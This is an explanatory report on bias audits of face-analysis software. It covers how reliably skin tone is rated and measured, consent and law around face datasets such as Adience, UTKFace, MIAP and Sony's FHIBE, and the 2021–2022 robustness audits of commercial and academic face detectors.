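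The two results are compatible because the ICC depends on how varied the people are. If people are spread evenly over all ten tones, the variance between them is 8.25. If disagreement between raters adds 0.5, the ICC is 8.25 / 8.75 = 0.94. If the same raters judged only people with tones 4, 5 and 6, in equal numbers, the variance between people would fall to 0.67 and the ICC to 0.57. A high ICC on a varied set of faces is weak evidence that raters can tell neighbouring tones apart.

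Where the raters live also matters. Schumann and colleagues asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to rate the same people. For one person, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about two would be expected by chance. The larger study of paid annotators, which is better evidence, also found differences between countries. The researchers recommend ten ratings per picture, two from each of five regions. Casual Conversations used eight raters, but Hazirbas and colleagues do not say where they lived. If all eight shared a regional tendency to rate people as lighter, adding up their votes would not remove it.

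### How well do ratings and photographs match measurements in person?

Raters can agree and still be wrong about a person's skin. Howard and colleagues tested how well photographs capture skin colour. Their study included 345 people, 181 Black and 164 White, at a biometrics laboratory in Maryland. They held a colorimeter, an instrument that measures colour under its own light, against both of each person's cheeks. They also calculated the lightness of the same faces in photographs from that day and from earlier visits, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

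Between the lightest and darkest of about 18 photographs of the same person, lightness differed by an average of 38 points for Black participants and 39 points for White participants. The two groups' averages differed by only 13 points. Two typical photographs of the same person would differ by less than the full range, but a single picture could still easily mislead an annotator.

| Photographs | Correlation with the instrument |
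|---|---|
| Various cameras and days | 0.45 |
| Various cameras on one day, adjusted for camera | 0.78 |
| One camera, corrected using a grey background | 0.92 |

Adjusting for the camera helped most. Auditors cannot do this for Adience or UTKFace, whose pictures come from many unknown cameras. This is less of a problem for Casual Conversations, whose raters saw several videos of each person.

Howard and colleagues also asked participants for their own Fitzpatrick type. Their answers correlated only moderately with measured skin lightness (a rank correlation of 0.51), and the correlation fell to 0.23 within each racial group. Howard and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the scale to evaluate computer vision. But they tested people's answers about sunburn, and the Casual Conversations labels are annotators' ratings of visible colour, so the result does not show how accurate those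 labels are.

Weir and colleagues compared ratings from photographs with the skin types a dermatologist had assigned to 64 patients in person. Online raters who saw only magnified pictures of small areas of skin chose the dermatologist's type 55.8% of the time. They did so most often for Type VI (79.6%) and Type I (74.2%), and least often for Type IV (36.1%). Raters who see a whole face have more information, so these figures may not apply to face datasets. Monk ratings also changed with the lighting. Ratings from photographs in ordinary white light were on average 0.7 steps lighter than ratings in person, while a filter that reduces glare made them slightly darker.

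### Calculating skin tone from pixels

Software can calculate a skin tone directly from an image, which is cheaper than hiring raters and gives the same answer every time. The usual measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which dermatologists and cosmetics researchers also use. It relies on a colour system in which L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow:

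ITA = arctan[(L − 50) / b] × 180° / π

A higher angle means lighter skin. Under one common conversion, angles above 28° correspond to Types I to III and lower angles to Types IV to VI. If a face has an L of 62 and a b of 18, its ITA is arctan(12 / 18), or 33.7°, which puts it in the lighter group.

Krishnapriya and colleagues compared ITA with their raters' combined judgements. The two agreed exactly on 56% of the mugshots and to within one type on 97%, about as well as two raters agree with each other. But the researchers had adjusted the boundaries between types to fit these images, so agreement would probably be worse on others.

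Lighting can change the result. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, used software to change the direction and strength of the light on a face, which altered L by up to 6 points. If L in the example fell from 62 to 56, the ITA would drop to 18.4° and the person would move to the darker group. A yellowish lamp or a camera's colour settings could have the same effect by raising b. If b rose to 26 while L stayed at 62, the ITA would be 24.8°.

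Even instruments held against the skin can give different readings for the same person. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) used two commercial devices on the foreheads of 52 people. Each device gave nearly the same reading twice, but one gave an ITA that was 35.73° lower on average than the other. In the most extreme case, it gave a reading typical of Type VI for someone who had reported Type I. The researchers note that there is no accepted true measure of skin tone for judging the devices. Auditors therefore should not mix readings from different devices. The discrepancy does not undermine Howard and colleagues' correlations, since a constant offset in their instrument would not change them.

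### Should auditors measure hue as well?

Two people with equally light skin can still differ in colour, because one person's skin may be redder and the other's yellower. Thong and colleagues therefore propose recording lightness (L) together with a hue angle:

hue = arctan(b / a)

One classification scheme counts skin as light if its lightness (L) is above 60 and as yellow if its hue angle is above 55°. It uses L instead of ITA because ITA and hue both depend on b, so the two measures would overlap.

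The case for measuring hue rests partly on studio portraits of people who reported their own ethnicity. Lightness was enough to separate White from Black faces, but White and Latino faces were equally light, and Asian faces differed from both mainly by being yellower. A dataset could therefore cover the full range from light to dark while leaving out many Asian and Indian people. In CelebAMask-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity pictures, 47% of faces were light and red, and 6% were dark and yellow.

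The researchers also found that hue can affect software. When they digitally made faces redder, the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector for people who were not smiling fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. In a test of face recognition, one model was right for 92.6% of pairs with dark, red skin and 96.8% of those with dark, yellow skin. These percentages imply only 12 errors in 161 pairs and 4 in 124, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

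Hue stayed stable when Thong and colleagues changed the direction and strength of the light, but this test did not include coloured light, which they acknowledge can alter apparent skin colour. If the face in the earlier example had an a value of 14, its hue angle would be 52.1°. The yellowish lamp that raised b to 26 would increase the angle to 61.7° and move the face from "red" to "yellow".

### How grouping the types changes the result

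Auditors often combine skin types to get larger groups. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest three groups, light (I–II), medium (III–IV) and dark (V–VI). In their 2021 audit, Dooley and colleagues compared Types IV to VI with Types I to III, as *Gender Shades* had done. Roughly 300 people with Type IV are therefore "medium" in the first grouping and "darker" in the second, where they make up almost a quarter of the darker group.

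The invented results below show how much this can matter.

| Type | People | Errors | Error rate | Rate in three pairs | Rate in two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| II | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| III | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| IV | 200 | 20 | 10.0% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| V | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| VI | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% |

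Grouping the skin types into three pairs makes the software seem about equally bad on medium and dark skin. Splitting them into two groups makes it seem to have a problem with dark skin in general. Neither grouping shows that it does worst on Type IV and no worse on Type III than on the lightest skin.

The two-group arrangement also puts its only boundary between Types III and IV, which raters find particularly hard to tell apart. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) had three non-experts label face images, then merged these two types because the raters could hardly distinguish them. Using three pairs keeps Types III and IV together but separates II from III and IV from V. An auditor can check whether a conclusion depends on the grouping by reporting results for all six types with their sample sizes, then trying both arrangements.

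### Why race is a poor substitute for skin type

Only Casual Conversations has skin-type labels, and UTKFace's race labels are a poor substitute because race and skin type do not match closely. In a study by Weir and colleagues, the ten patients with Type IV skin included four White people, two Black people, one Asian person and one American Indian. The study's 38 White patients ranged from Type I to Type V.

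In Howard and colleagues' study, race explained 72% of the variation in measured skin lightness, while participants' own Fitzpatrick types explained 48%. This seems to support using race, but everyone in the sample was Black or White, and lightness separates these two groups unusually well. Race is a much weaker guide to skin tone for the nearly 39% of UTKFace images labeled "Asian", "Indian" or "Others".

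Race also goes along with other visible differences, such as face shape and hair, so a gap between racial groups need not come from skin colour. Howard and colleagues showed with a simulation that an effect of skin colour can also be mistaken for an effect of race. They generated face-matching scores that depended on age, gender and skin lightness, but not on race, then ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to find which factors explained the scores.

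| Source of lightness values | Runs that selected lightness | Runs that selected race |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from various cameras and days | 29.2% | 99.6% |

When the lightness values taken from the photographs were poor, the procedure selected race because race predicted people's true skin lightness better than those values did. An auditor who finds a gap between UTKFace's racial groups should therefore report it as a gap between the dataset's race labels, without attributing it to skin tone or to race itself.

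## Did the people pictured agree, and what does consent change?

Of the four datasets, only Casual Conversations shows people who agreed to take part. Adience, UTKFace and MIAP contain photographs that were already online, and the people in them were not asked for their consent. Consent is an ethical matter, and it also affects who ends up in a dataset and which audits its owner permits.

### Who opted in to Adience?

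Phone owners shared the pictures in Adience by making their automatic Flickr backups public under a Creative Commons licence. They did not select the photographs individually, and the relatives, friends and strangers pictured did not agree to share them.

Harvey and LaPlace (2021), whose project Exposing.ai traces the origins of face datasets, found that Adience's face pictures came from 10,805 photographs in 168 Flickr accounts. If each account had one owner, at most 168 of Adience's 2,284 people, or about 7%, had any say in sharing the photographs. Eidinger and colleagues give a figure of about 200 albums, which would raise this limit to 9%.

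When Harvey and LaPlace checked, more than 9,000 of the photographs carried the notice "All Rights Reserved", so their owners no longer offered them for reuse. Adience's makers did not have to remove them, because a Creative Commons licence remains valid for anyone who obtained the picture while it applied. Many owners may have reconsidered sharing, although some may only have changed a setting for their whole account.

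Of the 17,643 Adience pictures with an age label, 6,983 (39.6%) show children aged 13 or under, counting the three youngest groups in the dataset's own table. (The share is 36% among pictures that also have a gender label.) At the dataset's average of about 12 pictures per person, this would be about 600 children. The youngest were two or under when photographed with an iPhone 5 or later, probably between late 2012 and 2014, so they are now roughly 12 to 17. Their parents may have chosen to back up the family photographs, but that is not the same as agreeing to let researchers label a child's face and train software on it.

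### What did the makers of UTKFace and MIAP offer instead?

On the UTKFace page, AICIP disclaims responsibility for the content of the images, states that copyright belongs to the original owners, and promises to delete a picture immediately if its owner gets in touch. But someone who appears in a picture often doesn't own it, and they would have to find it among more than 20,000 faces, with no names or source addresses to search. AICIP also cannot delete it from copies that other people have made, such as the one on Hugging Face.

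MIAP reuses openly licensed Flickr photographs from Open Images rather than collecting new ones. The people pictured had no chance to correct the age and gender labels that annotators gave them. The released data leaves out children's gender labels but still includes their pictures.

### Why is a Creative Commons licence not consent?

A licence can cover only the rights of the person who grants it. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a photograph and can let others copy and adapt it. The person pictured has separate rights under privacy and data-protection law, which the photographer cannot waive. The current version of the Creative Commons licences expressly excludes privacy and publicity rights.

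Suppose a wedding guest posts photographs online under a licence that allows copying. A researcher who copies them does not infringe the guest's copyright, but the bride, the waiters and the children in the pictures have not agreed to the posting or the copying.

A photographer can release a picture of a politician at a rally under an open licence without the politician's agreement, yet researchers still confuse such licences with consent. Mohsin and colleagues, who took pictures for IndicFairFace from Wikimedia Commons and other open-licence sites, write that using these sites ensures the people pictured "had implicitly or explicitly agreed to public use" of their images. Xiang and colleagues describe confusing the two as a mistake that many dataset makers have made.

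### Better representation means collecting more faces

Fairness audits make the problem harder, as Raji, Gebru and colleagues argue in *Saving Face* (2020). An auditor who finds too few darker-skinned women in a test set needs more pictures of them. But people from groups underrepresented in datasets are often also those the authorities watch most closely, so they have more to lose if their faces are in a public database. A successful audit may then lead a company to make its software better at recognising them. That helps them unlock their phones, but it may harm them if the police use the software at a protest.

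In 2019, the New York Daily News reported an extreme case in which contractors collecting face scans for Google sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards. Some workers said their managers had told them to conceal what they were doing. Google wanted the scans to make face unlock on its phones work for more people. The participants received payment, but anyone who did not know what the scans were for could not give informed consent.

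Buolamwini and Gebru avoided part of this dilemma in *Gender Shades* by using official portraits of members of parliament, who already have a public role. Such portraits don't include teenagers or people in dim light. Skipping tests also does harm, because errors that nobody measures are unlikely to be fixed. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, the lack of responsibly collected datasets has sometimes led developers not to check for bias at all.

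### The court cases over Diversity in Faces

IBM faced this dilemma with Diversity in Faces, which it released in January 2019 to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The dataset contained almost a million Flickr pictures with Creative Commons licences. IBM's software had measured each face, including the distances between its features, and estimated skin colour, age and gender.

In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had not told the people pictured that it was using their photos. One photographer with more than 700 pictures in the collection said none of the people in them had known. IBM would remove a picture if the photographer emailed a link to it, but had not published a list of the pictures it used. Creative Commons responded that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy.

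Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents who had uploaded photographs to Flickr, sued IBM in 2020 under their state's biometric privacy law. That September a federal judge in Chicago let most of the case proceed, rejecting IBM's argument that the law does not cover face measurements taken from photographs. They also sued companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft and Amazon.

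In October 2022, a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon, finding that the Illinois law did not apply to what they had done because their employees had downloaded and examined the dataset outside Illinois. The ruling therefore did not settle whether a fairness researcher needs consent to measure the faces in openly licensed photographs.

### What does the law require in Illinois and the EU?

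In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, though since 2024 they can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company. The Act excludes photographs and demographic data from its definition of biometric identifiers, so most of the risk comes from measuring faces rather than labelling pictures. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation treats a recognisable photograph as personal data, which nobody may process without a legal basis such as consent. It sets stricter rules for data that reveal racial or ethnic origin and for biometric data used to identify someone, but not for age or gender. The AI Act (2024) lets providers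 of high-risk AI systems process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when synthetic, anonymised or other data would not suffice. They must restrict access, not pass the data to others, and delete it afterwards, so the provision would not help someone publish a dataset with race labels. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. The European Parliament and the member states took up the amendment in 2026, so the text in force may have changed.

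### How did Sony AI recruit and pay people?

In November 2025, Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. The participants sent in pictures of themselves, including old ones, so the photographs date from 2011 to 2024.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony recruited people through four outside data companies, which it selected after considering ten and giving six a small trial. Participants had to be adults and to answer two of three English questions correctly, because all project materials were in English. Before signing the consent form, they learned that Sony would publish their pictures and personal details for developing and testing AI, and that others might misuse the pictures, for example to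 make deepfakes. Sony also told the companies not to reward participants for recruiting others and not to help them through sign-up, so that nobody would feel rushed or pressured.

Residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington, California, mainland China and countries under US sanctions could not take part in Sony's FHIBE dataset. Hutiri and Hoag do not explain the choice of states, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws on biometric data and California has a broad privacy law. Sony may have avoided some of the places where people have the strongest legal rights over their faces. It accepted people from the EU, however, and Xiang and colleagues believe FHIBE is the first public dataset of its kind to include pictures collected there with consent.

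Sony required the companies to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time each task took. The median payment to people who sent in pictures was 12 times that minimum.

Strangers in the background had not signed anything, so Sony used an image generator to paint over them, along with details such as number plates and bank cards. Staff then checked the pictures by hand. About 10% needed such changes, and the researchers found no significant effect on model performance.

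### What happens when someone withdraws?

Participants can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their payment. Sony aims to act within 30 days. It publishes a new version without the person's pictures and replaces them with similar ones if possible. Users must register with their name and email address, so Sony emails everyone who has downloaded the dataset to tell them to delete the old version. Participants acknowledge when they sign up that withdrawal does not affect software or publications others have already produced.

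Once Sony withdraws a version, nobody is allowed to keep it to repeat an earlier test exactly. If an auditor reruns the test on a newer version, a small change in the error rate could come from the replaced pictures instead of the software. Auditors should record the version they used and, when comparing two systems, test both on the same version.

### What did participants report about themselves?

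FHIBE's participants reported their own age, pronouns, nationality, ancestry and skin tone. Annotators labeled only what they could judge from the picture, such as the box around a face, head direction and the positions of points on the body. Because FHIBE has both face boxes and self-reported labels, an auditor can use it to test face detection directly, which is difficult with the other datasets.

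Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns instead of gender because people usually share their pronouns more openly than their gender. For ancestry, participants chose one or more world regions and could add a more precise one, such as Eastern Africa. The researchers preferred this to race because racial categories differ between countries. Participants could also write in their own answers, which Sony publishes only as "Not Listed" to protect their privacy.

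Sony accepts participants' answers about their pronouns and age because it has no way to verify them. Self-report may be a weakness for skin tone. Howard and colleagues found that self-reported Fitzpatrick types matched measured skin lightness only moderately well, so participants' answers are not necessarily more accurate than trained observers' ratings.

### How does it compare with earlier datasets?

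Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets that researchers had used in fairness tests. Most consisted of pictures copied from the internet, and only four came with any statement that the people pictured had consented. The datasets' makers had withdrawn seven of the 27, usually without a clear explanation, though copies of withdrawn datasets often continue to circulate.

Consent also varied in quality. The documentation for the second version of Casual Conversations mentions consent but, according to Xiang and colleagues, does not explain how Meta obtained it. People pictured in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes and families around the world, had consented to being photographed but not explicitly to the use of the photographs in AI.

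The table compares FHIBE with datasets covered in earlier sections. The variety score, or Vendi score, is roughly the number of completely different pictures that would have the same visual variety.

| Dataset | Consent | Variety score | Africa | Asia and Oceania | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAP | No | 151.2 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.2% | 42.8% |
| Casual Conversations, version 1 | Yes | 28.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
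| Casual Conversations, version 2 | Yes | 41.9 | 0% | 49.8% | 0% | 7.7% |
| FHIBE | Yes | 69.6 | 44.7% | 40.6% | 4.4% | 6.0% |

FHIBE is much more varied than either version of Casual Conversations, in which most people face the camera indoors, but less than half as varied as MIAP. People who photograph themselves for a paid project tend to stand near the middle of the picture with their whole body visible. This is probably why many models did better on FHIBE than on pictures from the internet. An auditor who used only FHIBE might therefore underestimate how often software fails in ordinary use.

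FHIBE is also unbalanced by region. It corrects the shortage of African faces in earlier datasets, but only 4.4% of its pictures come from Europe and 4.2% from Latin America and the Caribbean. Hutiri and Hoag also acknowledge that it has too few older people and too few people with lighter skin.

### What did the tests find?

Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, including face detection and face verification. For all but verification, they gave each model a score on each picture and compared groups using:

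disparity = 1 − (median score of the worst group / median score of the best group)

If the best group has a median score of 0.90 and the worst has 0.72, the disparity is 0.20. The analysis included only groups of at least ten people and differences that were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Models most often did best on people aged 18 to 29, those with lighter skin and those with Asian ancestry. They most often did worst on people aged 50 or over, those with darker skin and those with African ancestry. But this summary can describe a particular model poorly, as two face detectors show.

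| Face detector | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | She/her, skin Type I, Asian ancestry | He/him, skin Type II, African ancestry |
| MTCNN | She/her, skin Type II, African ancestry | He/him, skin Type IV, European ancestry |

Neither detector did worst on the darkest skin types. People with light skin and African ancestry appear in both the best and the worst groups, depending on the detector and their pronouns. Some of these groups may have had little more than ten people, so a few unusual pictures could have changed the ranking.

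Disparities were largest for groups defined by several labels, especially when these included both skin tone and ancestry. This is partly expected, because splitting people into more groups produces more extreme medians by chance, and the formula uses only the highest and lowest medians. The significance test removes differences that chance could easily explain, but the remaining ones can still look larger than they are.

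The more useful results explain why models fail. Face detectors did better on people who use she/her than on people who use he/him, as earlier research had also found. One reason, for RetinaFace, was that men without visible hair were often bald, which made the edge of the face harder to find. Women without visible hair were more often wearing close-fitting headwear that left the outline clear. A developer who knew only that the detector missed more men might collect more pictures of men, when pictures of bald people would help more.

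In face verification, models did worse on people who use she/her. The researchers traced this to hairstyles, which varied more between pictures of the same woman. They point out that a developer could make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces. A detailed diagnosis can therefore sometimes replace collecting more faces, which partly resolves the dilemma in *Saving Face*.

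Person detectors were more accurate on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but on lighter-skinned people in Meta's FACET dataset. Body position and objects blocking the view seem to explain much of this difference. When the researchers looked only at FHIBE pictures showing most of the body, one detector's accuracy no longer differed significantly between skin tones. This does not rule out an effect of skin tone, because a real difference is harder to detect with fewer pictures.

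The researchers also tested two models that combine pictures and text. CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use he/him and 38% of those who use she/her. They asked BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, what crime a person had committed. It gave toxic answers more often for people with African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use he/him.

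### What did consent cost?

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, but released only 10,318 of them. The table shows what happened to most of the others.

| Reason for removal | Pictures removed | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality or not what Sony had specified | 6,868 | 21,835 |
| Problem with a consent or copyright form | 5,855 | 15,980 |
| Signs that someone else might have sent in the picture | 3,848 | About 12,100 |

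Random removals from groups with more pictures than Sony needed probably account for most of the remaining difference. Collection therefore cost about $30 per published picture. Checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000, bringing the total to about $74 per picture. That excludes the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project for at least part of its two to three years.

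A fifth of all the pictures failed because of their forms, even though consent was the purpose of the project. The suspected fraud is more worrying, because it could mean that the person pictured never agreed. Sony searched the internet for copies of the pictures and looked for inconsistencies, such as a landmark in the wrong country. It then searched more thoroughly for pictures of a random sample of 400 of the 2,017 people who remained, found 14 of those people (3.5%) online and removed them. If the same rate applied to the 1,617 people outside the sample, about 57 of them would also have pictures online. Some may have posted the pictures themselves, so finding a picture online does not show that the person didn't consent.

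High pay may have encouraged the fraud. The data companies offered more money for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, which gave others a reason to send in pictures of strangers from those groups. The pictures Sony removed were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin, so the removals worsened the shortage of both groups.

Splitting FHIBE's people by age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone also produces very small groups, 1,234 in all, with a median of nine pictures each. FHIBE has about six pictures per main participant, so nine pictures might show only one or two people. It cannot replace Adience for tests on children's faces, because all its participants were adults.

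### Which audits do Sony's terms rule out?

Sony allows companies as well as researchers to use FHIBE, but only to measure or reduce bias. According to Hutiri and Hoag, nobody may use it to test tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, or certain high-risk tools in areas such as education, work and immigration. They add that users may not infer participants' gender, race or other sensitive characteristics from the pictures.

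These rules protect participants from contributing to software they might object to, but they also exclude some of the most important audits. An auditor could not use FHIBE to check whether a police face recognition system makes more mistakes on darker-skinned people. Read literally, the rules also forbid repeating *Gender Shades* on FHIBE, because a gender classifier infers gender from a picture. Xiang and colleagues did something very similar when they tested CLIP.

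Users also may not create derivative works from the pictures. This could rule out tests with image corruption, because a blurred copy might count as a derivative work. Dooley and colleagues left Casual Conversations out of their 2022 audit because of a similar restriction.

Sony also has a commercial interest in the method. Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* records that Sony AI funded the whole project and that Sony has a pending patent application covering parts of the dataset's specification and annotation techniques. This does not make the results wrong, but the comparison in which Sony's dataset beat 27 others comes from Sony itself. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* notes that Meta had already released FACET for fairness testing in 2023, although Meta built it from licensed pictures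 rather than pictures sent in by consenting participants.

### Has FHIBE replaced the older datasets?

FHIBE has had some use outside Sony. A hackathon project, *Fingerprint² Bench* (2025), used 3,000 FHIBE pictures to test five small models that combine pictures and text. Africa scored worst of six regions in 14 of 25 combinations of model and test, and chance alone would produce about four. The project's page has no named authors and gives few details of the method, so this is weak evidence about the models.

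Researchers were still using older datasets in late 2026. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, an audit from October of that year, tested whether models that locate people from a written description favour one group, for example when asked to point to a criminal. Its real photographs came from MIAP, FairFace and PHASE, whose labels annotators had assigned from appearance. The researchers acknowledged that these labels do not record how people identify themselves. They published the pictures' ID numbers and a program that rebuilds the test from the original datasets, rather than new copies of the faces. If the host of an original dataset deletes someone's picture, anyone who later downloads that dataset to rebuild the test will not receive it.

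## What did the audit that used all four datasets find?

In May 2021, Dooley and colleagues ran pictures from Adience, Casual Conversations, MIAP and UTKFace through face detectors sold by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They tested whether blur, noise and other image corruption disrupted the detectors more for some groups than for others. The detectors changed their output more often for older people, men, people with darker skin and people in dim light. Two follow-up papers in 2022 added three detectors from academic research and largely confirmed these results. The companies have had more than five years to change their products since the 2021 tests, so the figures are of historical interest.

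### How the audit worked

The researchers randomly sampled 66,662 pictures: 14,919 from Adience, 21,444 from Casual Conversations (one frame per video), 8,194 from MIAP and 22,105 from UTKFace. They took at most 1,500 from any intersectional group so that the largest groups would not dominate the results.

They then made 75 degraded copies of each picture, using 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a test of how well image-recognition software works on degraded pictures. They include random noise, several kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Including the originals, each detector processed 5,066,312 pictures. The experiment cost about $17,500.

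None of the datasets includes the correct rectangle around each face, so the researchers compared the number of faces each detector found in the clean picture with the number it found in each corrupted copy. They counted any difference as an error. A group's error rate is the share of its corrupted copies that produced an error.

This measures stability, not accuracy. If a detector misses a woman's face in both the clean picture and the blurred copy, the audit records no error because the two results match. In the invented example below, each picture shows one person, and blur never makes the detector find a face it missed in the clean picture.

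| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 100 | 100 |
| Faces found in the clean pictures | 98 | 80 |
| Faces found in the blurred copies | 88 | 72 |
| Errors the audit counts | 10 | 8 |
| Faces missed in the blurred copies | 12 | 28 |

The audit would report that the detector handles group B slightly better, although it misses more than twice as many people from that group in the blurred copies.

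Counting faces causes other problems in photographs of several people. If blur hides one face and the detector mistakes a lamp for another, the total stays the same. Crowded pictures also have more chances to produce an error. If each face has a 10% chance of being missed, the count changes in 10% of pictures of one person and 41% of pictures of five. MIAP averages 4.5 boxes per photograph. The researchers put each MIAP picture in one age and gender group but do not explain whose labels they used when a picture showed several people. If some groups appear in more crowded scenes, their error rates will be higher for that reason alone.

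To check the face-count measure, the researchers drew face rectangles by hand on 772 pictures, 1.2% of the sample. They used these to calculate precision, the share of a detector's rectangles that are correct. Precision and the face-count error had a correlation of 0.91. This supports using face counts for an overall result, but the paper does not give the correlation for each group. Precision also does not count missed faces, so a detector that finds three of the five faces in a group photograph and nothing else has perfect precision.

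The researchers state that errors on clean pictures were far below 1%, which would mean that few faces were missed twice. They do not explain how they measured these errors, and under their rule, comparing a clean picture with itself can never produce an error.

### What were the results in 2021?

The table shows error rates by gender, followed by two odds ratios from a statistical model that adjusts for the other labels, the type of corruption and the company.

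| Dataset | Error rate, women | Error rate, men | Odds ratio, men to women | Odds ratio, oldest to youngest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 18.8% | 19.8% | 1.08 | 1.36 |
| Casual Conversations | 8.9% | 9.6% | 1.13 | 1.46 |
| MIAP | 13.7% | 15.4% | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| UTKFace | About 9.0% | About 9.0% | 0.95 | 1.33 |

The odds of an error are its probability divided by the probability of no error. An error rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25, and a rate of 25% gives odds of 0.33, so the odds ratio is 1.33. The model treats every corrupted copy as a separate observation. This makes even tiny differences statistically significant, so the size of a difference is more informative than its significance.

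The oldest group had higher odds of error than the youngest in all four datasets, but on Adience most of this gap is between children and adults. In a model with all eight age groups, the odds were 31% higher for people aged 60 and over than for babies and toddlers, and 28% higher for the group the audit lists as 25 to 35. Amazon's detector did slightly worse on that group than on the oldest. For Casual Conversations and UTKFace, the researchers write that the likelihood of error rises by 2.3% and 2.7% for every ten years of age. Their tables imply larger increases in the odds, of about 7% and 4%.

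Men had slightly higher error rates than women in three datasets. On Casual Conversations the gap grew with age. Men's odds of error were 4% higher than women's at ages 19 to 45 and 14% higher at 65 and over. On UTKFace the researchers report no significant difference between men's and women's error rates, but in the adjusted model men had 5% lower odds of error, mainly because Google's detector did better on men.

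MIAP also includes people whose gender presentation the annotators marked as unknown. The error rate for this group was 19.3%, or 19.9% without the young people whose gender labels Google had removed. The researchers suggest that these faces may be hidden or small. If so, the "unknown" label mostly marks difficult pictures, and we can learn little from the high error rate about how people present their gender.

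On Casual Conversations, the error rate was 8.5% for skin types I to III and 9.7% for types IV to VI. It was 7.8% in bright frames and 12.5% in dim ones. The gap between skin types was widest among men aged 19 to 45, where there were 27 errors for darker-skinned men for every 20 for lighter-skinned men.

Lighting explains some of the gap between skin types. By the paper's counts, 36% of the frames of darker-skinned people were dim, compared with 21% of the frames of lighter-skinned people. That difference alone would produce a gap of about 0.7 percentage points, more than half of the 1.2 points observed. But darker-skinned people still had 10% higher odds of error after adjustment for lighting, age and gender. The difference between skin types was larger in bright frames (9% higher odds) than in dim ones (3%).

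### How accurate were Amazon's gender and age estimates?

Amazon's software also estimated each person's gender and age. The researchers compared these estimates with what Casual Conversations participants had reported about themselves, so this part of the audit does measure accuracy. For gender, they left out anyone not labeled "male" or "female" because Amazon's software had no other categories.

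The researchers report that the software misgendered 9.1% of clean pictures and 21.6% of corrupted ones. With zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, it misgendered 61%, which is worse than random guessing, probably because the researchers counted missing answers as wrong. Their gender analysis includes every picture of the remaining participants, but about 6% of pictures are missing from their age analysis, presumably because Amazon's software found no face in them. If so, the software gave the wrong gender in only about 16% of corrupted pictures.

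Amazon gives age as a range, and the researchers used its midpoint. The midpoint differed from the participant's stated age by an average of 5.9 years on clean pictures and 8.3 years on corrupted ones.

With clean and corrupted pictures combined, the odds of a gender error were 11% higher for men than for women, 7% higher for darker-skinned people and 34% higher in dim light. *Gender Shades* had found more errors on women. The two results are hard to compare because Amazon's detector failed to detect men's faces more often, and the audit probably counted those failures as gender errors.

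### What changed in 2022?

In January 2022, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* added three publicly available detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. It left out Casual Conversations because of the dataset's licence, and it replaced the face count with average precision, a stricter measure.

The researchers still used the detector's output on the clean picture as the reference, but they now compared the positions of the rectangles. In the version they published that November, they averaged the results over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Suppose a detector finds one face in both pictures, so the face count would record no error, but the rectangle in the corrupted copy has shifted and the overlap is only 0.72. The score is 0.5 because the two rectangles match at the five thresholds up to 0.70 but not at the other five.

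A face missed both times still doesn't count against the detector. The researchers defend their choice of reference because, they argue, using rectangles drawn by people would mix the effect of the corruption with other differences between the detector and the annotators. That is reasonable for a study of corruption, but a reader who wants to know whose faces a detector misses needs those rectangles.

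The odds ratios below compare how stable the academic detectors were for women and men. Values above 1 mean that a detector was more stable for women.

| Detector | Adience | MIAP | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MogFace | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| TinaFace | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| YOLO5Face | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.97 |

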